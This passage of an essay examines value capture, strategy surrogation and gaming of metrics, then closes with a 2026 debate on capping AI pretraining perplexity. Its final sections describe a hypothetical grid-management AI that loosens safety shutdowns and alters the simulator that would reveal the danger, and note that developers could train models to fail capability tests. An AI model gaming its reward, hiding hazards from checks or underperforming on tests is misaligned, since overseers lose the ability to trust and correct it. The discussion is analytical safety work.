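1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or only half formed.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or turned into a number.
3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

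Nguyen opens with a story about a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley. Both friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their step total for the day. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear number for steps but none for art or friendship. The story is second-hand, and it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common such cases are.

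Someone who chooses the number freely can still meet the conditions for value capture, and many people buy a Fitbit hoping for that effect. Getting a value from other people isn't enough for capture. A friend taught Nguyen to enjoy jazz, but Nguyen later developed his own tastes. Capture also doesn't always show in what people say. An academic may sincerely say they love truth, yet judge every article by its citations and the rank of the journal.

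Nguyen exempts proxies that people keep under reflective control. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after years at a laptop may need a simple daily target and choose a step count. If they ask every few months whether the walking has helped, and are ready to change or drop the target, they are still guided by the richer idea of health. On an ordinary day, this walker would look the same as John or Shelley. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started with such a purpose and years later found they had forgotten it.

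His main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*. Before the ranking, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools specialised in research, some in corporate law and some in serving poor communities. The ranking depends mostly on new students' grades and admission-test scores and on graduates' employment. A school that put its own mission first fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

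Nguyen counts most of the students as captured, but not the administrators, because they had to respond to the ranking whatever they valued. In the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder examined, most students seemed to want the "best" school and to let the ranking define "best". This suggests capture, but employers read the ranking too, so a student who writes only about rank may want a good job and take its link to rank for granted. To tell which, we would need to know whether students would still choose a higher-ranked school over a lower-ranked one that led to the same jobs.

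The Human Development Index is a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became intent on moving up the list, although no reward depended on it. Nguyen sees this as the capture of whole governments. Some ministers may also have wanted good headlines, which would make them more like the teacher who games the marks.

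### Why clear numbers win

Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a statement that is easy to process, such as one they have seen before or one in a legible typeface. Ease is sometimes a fair guide, since people find it easier to follow a subject they know well. Nguyen suggests that people trust numbers for the same reason, because everyone is used to them, so a school's rank of 14 seems more trustworthy than a vague feeling of belonging there. This is still a conjecture, since the findings he cites concern typefaces and repetition.

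Numbers also relieve people of hard comparisons. A parent with a free evening has to weigh time with the children against a hobby or unanswered email, and has no common scale for comparing them. If one measurable thing matters most, the choice is easy and success is obvious. Nguyen compares this with games, where players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done.

In public, people can cite a number instead of explaining themselves. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about Nguyen's 2026 book of the same name, recounts that he took up yo-yoing and got odd looks when he mentioned it at dinner parties. He could not convey its appeal there, but everyone would have understood at once if he had been trying to beat a record. Similarly, Nguyen has seen committees agree that they care most about an aim such as fostering curiosity, and then make their daily decisions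 by whatever clear figures they had.

Drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, Nguyen explains that people can easily use numbers outside the setting that produced them because the numbers' makers have removed whatever only an insider would understand. An average mark leaves out the context that a teacher's account of a pupil would include, which makes it both easier to defend and less informative.

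### Values that no longer fit

Nguyen's main complaint is that a captured value fits a person's life badly. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He then began looking for interesting climbs and doing them as gracefully as he could, and he came home restored. The scale was a poor goal for him even though it measured difficulty as well as before, so value capture can do harm without a Goodhart effect.

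Nguyen also objects that people let others decide what they should value. In the abstract of a draft, he called this deliberation a central component of autonomy. He is less sure in the published paper, because everyone gets values from family and culture, and a Fitbit may help people do what they had already resolved to do. He therefore bases the objection on results. People know things about their own lives that no institution can know, but they have to accept or reject a ready-made score as it is, like a software licence. This argument is more modest, because it gives little reason to object when a ready-made goal happens to suit someone, as a marathon time suits some runners.

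Nguyen argues that a better metric would not solve the problem, because institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A king who gave each soldier one hide would have treated them more equally than one who gave each ten acres, since some acres are barren. But only local people could judge how much land made a hide, whereas a distant official could administer acres.

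Letting people choose their own targets only partly helps. In a lightly fictionalised example, Nguyen and other humanities staff at his university, trying to defend their departments, agreed to seek 5 per cent more posts and, in the longer term, a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted more creative work, but nobody could track creativity over many years and changes of staff. He calls this value swamping. The group sets its own values but can keep only those that work on a large scale. He thinks the loss is worth accepting for vaccination or carbon emissions, where millions of people have to coordinate, but sees much less reason for everyone to share one standard of fitness, music or family life.

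### Managers who mistake the measure for the strategy

Experiments have tested surrogation more directly than value capture. Suppose a company's strategy is to satisfy its customers, and it measures satisfaction with a survey. A manager can choose between a project that would raise the survey score by ten points but satisfaction by only two, and one that would raise the score by four and satisfaction by eight. Choosing the first project may be self-interest if the manager's pay depends on the score, but self-interest cannot explain the choice if pay does not depend on the score or if the first project would cost the manager money.

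*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects this mistake. Participants were most prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less prone when it depended on several. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and when maximising the measure left participants worse off, so greed was not the whole explanation. The researchers had predicted the result from the theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Someone asked "Are customers satisfied?" may readily answer "What is the survey score?" instead, but when there are several scores, no single one is the obvious substitute.

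In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) gave a short business case to 80 online workers, who stood in for managers and could earn up to $9. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Whether the imaginary company had a controlling or a flexible culture made no difference, but with only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some participants on performance pay may also simply have chosen what paid best. Incentives are not necessary for surrogation. In 2021 Paul Black and colleagues found that people began to surrogate on a measure just because they had received it, even after being told that it counted no more towards their pay than other measures did.

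Researchers have found several things that reduce the mistake:

- Choi, Hecht and Tayler let some participants choose the strategy. According to *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), choosing reduced surrogation, but deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not.
- In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), managers who could adapt their own measures surrogated less, provided that the business environment was changing quickly and that investing in one thing meant giving up another.
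- Jeremiah Bentley reported in 2019 that people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in words.

*An Fmri Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* adds that people with more brain activity and longer response times surrogated less. It concludes that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. But the association might also arise because people who already see the difference between the measure and the strategy have more to think about. Deliberation alone did not help in the 2013 study, which is another reason for caution.

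Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang ran the 2023 experiment. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, they stress that surrogating managers do not ignore the strategy on purpose. The article's most famous example, the American bank Wells Fargo, fits this only partly. The bank sought more accounts per customer, and the result was 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. Executives may well have mistaken the number of accounts for strong customer relationships, but an employee who opened an account that nobody had asked for probably did not.

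These experiments show that people confuse a measure with what it represents, sometimes within a single session. Nguyen claims that people come to care about the measure for years afterwards, which the experiments do not show. His evidence is interviews, histories and his own career. In *Value Capture in Philosophy*, published on Daily Nous, he recalls that he entered philosophy for its large, strange questions, became obsessed with journal rankings, and found himself writing articles that bored him. He eventually went back to the questions, so capture need not be permanent.

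### What *The Score* changes

In his 2026 book, *The Score*, Nguyen asks why the scoring systems that spoil work and education make games so enjoyable. He answers that players control the score. They adopt a goal for an evening, often for the struggle rather than the victory, and can drop it whenever they like. 99% Invisible reports that Nguyen gets bored within a minute of just standing by a river, but fly fishing absorbs him for hours. The paper stressed that a standard number fits individual lives badly, while the book puts more weight on who sets the number and whether anyone can escape it.

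This makes advice harder to give, because people can quit a game freely but may lose their job if they ignore an employer's targets. Nguyen recommends keeping an ironic distance from scores. A broadcaster, for example, would pursue subscribers in order to communicate, and would give some up to communicate better. He also urges people to redesign the scores they control. Students in his class on the ethics of technology now design their own grading system. He is delighted with the outcome, though he reports no comparison with other classes. He says he cares less about the system than about the argument over what education is for.

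### What scores do for outsiders and beginners

Defenders of measurement had answered similar warnings years earlier. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* argues that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. It also quotes the historian Jerry Muller, a leading critic, as saying the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation". So the two sides disagree more about how often measuring turns into fixation than about whether to measure.

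A metric can widen attention as well as narrow it. A school's staff may think it is doing well until they count how few of its poorer pupils pass. Nguyen himself says that clear police statistics in New York exposed corruption and bias before officers learned to manipulate them, though he admits that he learned the story from the television drama *The Wire*. People whose work is dominated by a single number may also want more measurement. In *The Ambiguous Impact of Performance Measurement on Service Quality*, one unit manager says the ten most important things the unit has to answer for are "budget and economy from number one to ten". The managers in that study still distinguished the budget from good service, and they wanted measures of what mattered to them but could not work out how to quantify it.

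Common measures also protect people who lack connections. Before the law school ranking, an applicant with lawyers in the family could ask them which schools were good, while others had to rely on brochures and visits they might not be able to afford. A soldier would have had trouble proving that a local official had cheated him of part of a hide, but anyone can measure ten acres. Nguyen's account is consistent with this, because he objects to adopting the ranking as a value, not to consulting it. But he praises the soul-searching that applicants used to do and says little about those who had to do it with poor information.

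Beginners pose a harder problem for Nguyen. Someone who has never exercised has no rich idea of fitness for a step count to replace, and may discover the pleasure of walking only because of the count. Similarly, Nguyen used the difficulty scale to guide his climbing at first and found a better goal later. His definition covers people whose values are still forming, so he has to claim that the ready-made number often stops those values from developing further. Researchers could test this by following new Fitbit users for several years and recording how many took up other kinds of exercise, how many went on counting steps, and how many gave up.

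## Using a proxy as a target with less damage

Schools, hospitals and governments will keep setting targets, so it matters which precautions limit the harm. Manheim describes many of them and warns that each has drawbacks. Ideally a metric would be cheap, quick, simple, fair, trusted and hard to corrupt, but improving one of these qualities usually worsens another. A precaution may also reduce one kind of damage but not others. For example, secret exam questions make coaching harder, but the pupils with the highest marks will still have had more luck than average.

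### Aiming closer to the goal

One remedy is to replace the proxy with a measure closer to the goal. Nutrition researchers, for example, can measure what people eat or test them for nutrients instead of asking them about their diets. When fewer steps separate the measure from the goal, people have fewer ways to improve the measure without advancing the goal. England's waiting-time targets and central banks' inflation targets probably remained useful partly because the public cares about waits and prices in themselves.

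Measures closer to the goal tend to be slow and expensive. In a development impact bond, for example, investors pay for a social programme and get their money back, with a return, if it succeeds. A programme meant to raise children's adult earnings would take decades to show results, but the bond has to pay out within a few years, so its designers must reward something earlier, such as test scores. Using a closer measure also requires people to agree on the goal. If half a committee wants a school to produce engineers and the other half wants it to produce citizens, Manheim recommends that they negotiate before anyone chooses a metric.

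Designers can also try to game a target themselves before they adopt it. This takes little effort, but closing every loophole they find may do harm. For example, a ministry that counts classroom hours discourages teachers from planning lessons. If it then also prescribes hours for planning and for meeting colleagues, teachers can no longer decide which activity would most help their own class.

### Weaker rewards and "good enough"

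A smaller reward gives people less reason to neglect what isn't measured, which is why the teacher in the earlier example replaced lessons with exam drill only when the bonus was large enough. Rewarding people for reaching a fixed level, with nothing extra for exceeding it, also reduces the pressure. According to Manheim, salespeople with a fixed sales target are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or annoy customers.

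A fixed level has the same problems as a cut-off, including complacency among those who have reached it. Countries that beat easy emissions targets could sell their surplus as credits to countries that had missed theirs, and had no reason to aim higher. Manheim suggests a tax might have worked better, since it rewards every further reduction. Even an upper limit can become a target. Regulators cap the hours that airline crews may work, and once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Some crews may now work longer than before the rule.

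Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical reason for limiting how hard a proxy is optimised. Their agent uses a proxy for its designer's wishes to choose a policy. They compare the outcome with the best the designer could expect from a policy chosen without knowing those wishes or the circumstances. They prove that, however little information the proxy may carry about the designer's wishes, some proxy and some level of "optimisation pressure" will beat this baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

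In an invented example, a school has 1,000 lesson plans that look equally good. A consultant can predict how much each would raise exam scores, but not how much pupils would learn. Of these plans, 500 would raise both scores and learning by 6 points, and 499 would raise both by 2. The last plan exploits a loophole and would raise scores by 10 points without improving learning. The school picks a plan at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the predicted gain in scores and λ is the optimisation pressure. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' model behaves this way when all the policies look equally good.

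| Pressure (λ) | Chance of picking the loophole | Average gain in learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all plans equally likely) | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 |

The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes. It also assumes that the policies that look best beforehand may differ in how good they really are, since otherwise the proxy couldn't help to choose a better one. The limited agent chooses only among those policies, so caution is built into the model.

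The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy exists. If scores and learning were negatively correlated across the plans, even slight pressure would do harm. The theorem also doesn't give the best level of pressure, and in the example the proxy is useful at λ = 1 and disastrous at λ = 2. In the experiments on reward models, the researchers found the turning point only because they had a more trusted standard to compare with the proxy.

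The same paper also proves that an unlimited agent, which knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy, will end in catastrophe unless the proxy carries enough information about the designer's wishes. The paper defines catastrophe as falling below a safety threshold. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages the software of an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages. It loosens the safety settings that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

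The amount of information a proxy needs depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where pursuing an arbitrary objective scores about 0.001. By the formula, the proxy then needs at least half a megabyte of information if a capable agent could bring about any given outcome in at most one environment in a million, and at least 500 gigabytes if the figure is one in a trillion. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of similar ones. A second version relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another.

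### Several measures at once

If a school's rating is based equally on reading and arithmetic alone, science, art and sport don't count towards it. Adding even a rough measure, such as the hours pupils spend in art lessons, gives the school less reason to abolish those lessons. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that using several measures also makes surrogation less likely.

Combining measures also reduces the effect of luck, as long as their errors are independent. In the earlier example, learning accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in marks. Averaging two such tests would raise that to 89 per cent. But if the same coaching inflates both marks equally, averaging doesn't reduce the inflation, so Manheim warns against adding measures that people can exploit in the same way. Testing more subjects, for example, won't stop pupils from cheating, and it takes up more lesson time.

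A single total can also hide what its parts would show. Suppose disadvantaged pupils average 52 marks in one region and 50 in another, and other pupils average 72 and 70. The first region teaches both groups better. But if 70 per cent of its pupils are disadvantaged, compared with 20 per cent in the second, its overall average is 58 and the second region's is 66. Manheim cites a comparison by Liebowitz and Kelly in which rankings of American school results changed markedly for this reason. Publishing the parts separately avoids the error but doesn't give people the single number many of them wanted.

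Some of the measures can be human judgements. Programmers who rate one another's work will notice rushed, sloppy code that a count of finished tasks would reward. But such ratings take time and encourage flattery, or backstabbing if only a few people can win.

### Secret and random measures

People can't prepare for a measure they don't know about, which is why examiners keep their questions secret. This protection weakens over time, because anyone who sees who got the rewards can work out what counted, and officials can leak the details. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when designers use them once and then change them. An employer could also choose the measure after the work is done, but employees may suspect, perhaps rightly, that the choice favours somebody. One compromise is to announce a list of measures in advance and let an outsider decide later which to drop, or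 to set their weights at random.

The economist Edward Lazear showed in 2006 that keeping a test's content secret can weaken the incentive to learn as well as reduce gaming. Suppose an exam tests 40 topics out of 1,000, for one mark each, and learning a topic takes effort that a pupil values at £2. A pupil who values each mark at £40 and knows which topics will come up will learn all 40. If the topics are secret, each has a 4 per cent chance of coming up, so learning it is worth only £1.60 and the pupil learns nothing. But if the pupil values each mark at £60, learning a secret topic is worth £2.40, and the pupil learns all 1,000. Secrecy therefore works better when rewards are large and the material is easy.

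An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence for random checks. Factories hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and repeated a random sample of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories cut their pollution. Because the auditors' pay changed too, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the random checks.

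### Unrewarded audits and retirement

A second measure that carries no reward can reveal gaming, as the retests by Koretz and colleagues and in Chicago did, though it can't prevent it. A company that pays staff for sales can likewise track repeat purchases and complaints, because pushy selling soon affects both.

The audit is useful only while nobody has a reason to prepare for it. England's phonics check for six-year-olds was first used to find children at risk of struggling with reading, and later to judge teachers and schools. Manheim gives it as an example of a diagnostic measure turning into a target. A survey that tests only a sample of pupils and publishes no results for individual schools gives schools less reason to prepare.

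Designers should also set a review date for each measure and decide in advance what would trigger an earlier review. A sensible trigger is a gain on the rewarded measure that does not appear on the unrewarded one. Replacing the measure removes the benefit of past coaching, but only until teachers get used to the new one, as they did in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied. Each replacement also interrupts the record, so parents can't easily tell whether schools have improved since before the change.

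### Muller and the defenders of measurement

Jerry Muller, a critic of "metric fixation", would use far fewer metrics. Manheim quotes him as saying, "Not all problems are soluble, and even fewer are soluble by metrics." In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), Muller argued that numerical rewards do particular harm where people already care about doing the work well.

Some good evidence supports Muller. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons began to select healthier patients. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that results got worse overall, especially for the sickest patients. Manheim also cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues on Nigeria's civil service. Offices that gave staff more discretion completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. The Nigerian evidence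 is weaker, because managers may monitor staff more closely where projects are already going badly.

Defenders of metrics reply that officials who stop measuring still make judgements, and that judgement without measurement can hide bias and failure. A school district in Florida used to rely on parents and teachers to suggest children for its gifted programme. In the mid-2000s it began to test every child in second grade. David Card and Laura Giuliano found that many more poor, Black and Hispanic children got in, even though the standard for entry had not changed. Teachers and parents had been overlooking these children, and nobody could have known how many without the test.

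Both sides can be right about these cases, because nobody in Florida earned anything from the children's scores, while surgeons' reputations depended on their death rates. Measuring was useful in Florida, and the surgical case shows the danger of making careers depend on the result. Manheim also recommends separating measurement from rewards. A manager can use performance figures to decide who should mentor whom, and leave them out of the annual bonus. But a general rule against rewards goes too far, since English hospitals shortened their waits when managers' jobs depended on it. A school that wants to replace its targets with teachers' judgement should therefore test that judgement against later results too.

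### A limit on perplexity

AI developers are now debating whether perplexity, a measure from their research, could serve as a safety limit. They train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and a program rewards its successes. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

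On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

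The goal is to keep AI within people's ability to control it, and the loss stands in for how capable a model is. The loss has some merit as a sign of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in between must have come from later training. The blog adds that developers' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into units differently and use different data.

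On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of his company's models and called loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. In Parker's terms, a measure that is adequate for forecasting may not be adequate for deciding which models to hold back.

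The first drawback Kaplan gives is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), reports his figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

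Across many models, the gap is large, but a cap on perplexity would still have some effect. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best such models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the figure would carry over. The Lucas critique applies again, because developers built these models without a cap on perplexity. Under a cap, they would put more effort into later training, and the 52 per cent could rise.

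Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game, since a developer near the limit would want its model to look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to words containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual way of dividing up text was a trick or a real improvement. The objection applies to any ceiling on ability, because it is easier to score below one's ability than above it, as when a pupil fails an exam on purpose. If the ceiling were based on capability tests, a developer could train a model to fail them.

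Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, every developer could respect the limit and still make AI harder to control. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused discoveries could leak, or cause a sudden jump when the limit ended.

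Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the goal and cover the stage that loss leaves out. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki had already mentioned "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but still favour a limit, because it would provide more time and developers could amend it. They want a third party to enforce the limit, and think it could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

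On this evidence, an unusually low loss is a good reason to examine a model closely before training it further, but a loss above the limit is poor evidence that a model is safe. A fixed limit would also let through more capable models every year as later training improved, so any agreement would need a date by which developers must recheck what a given loss implies.
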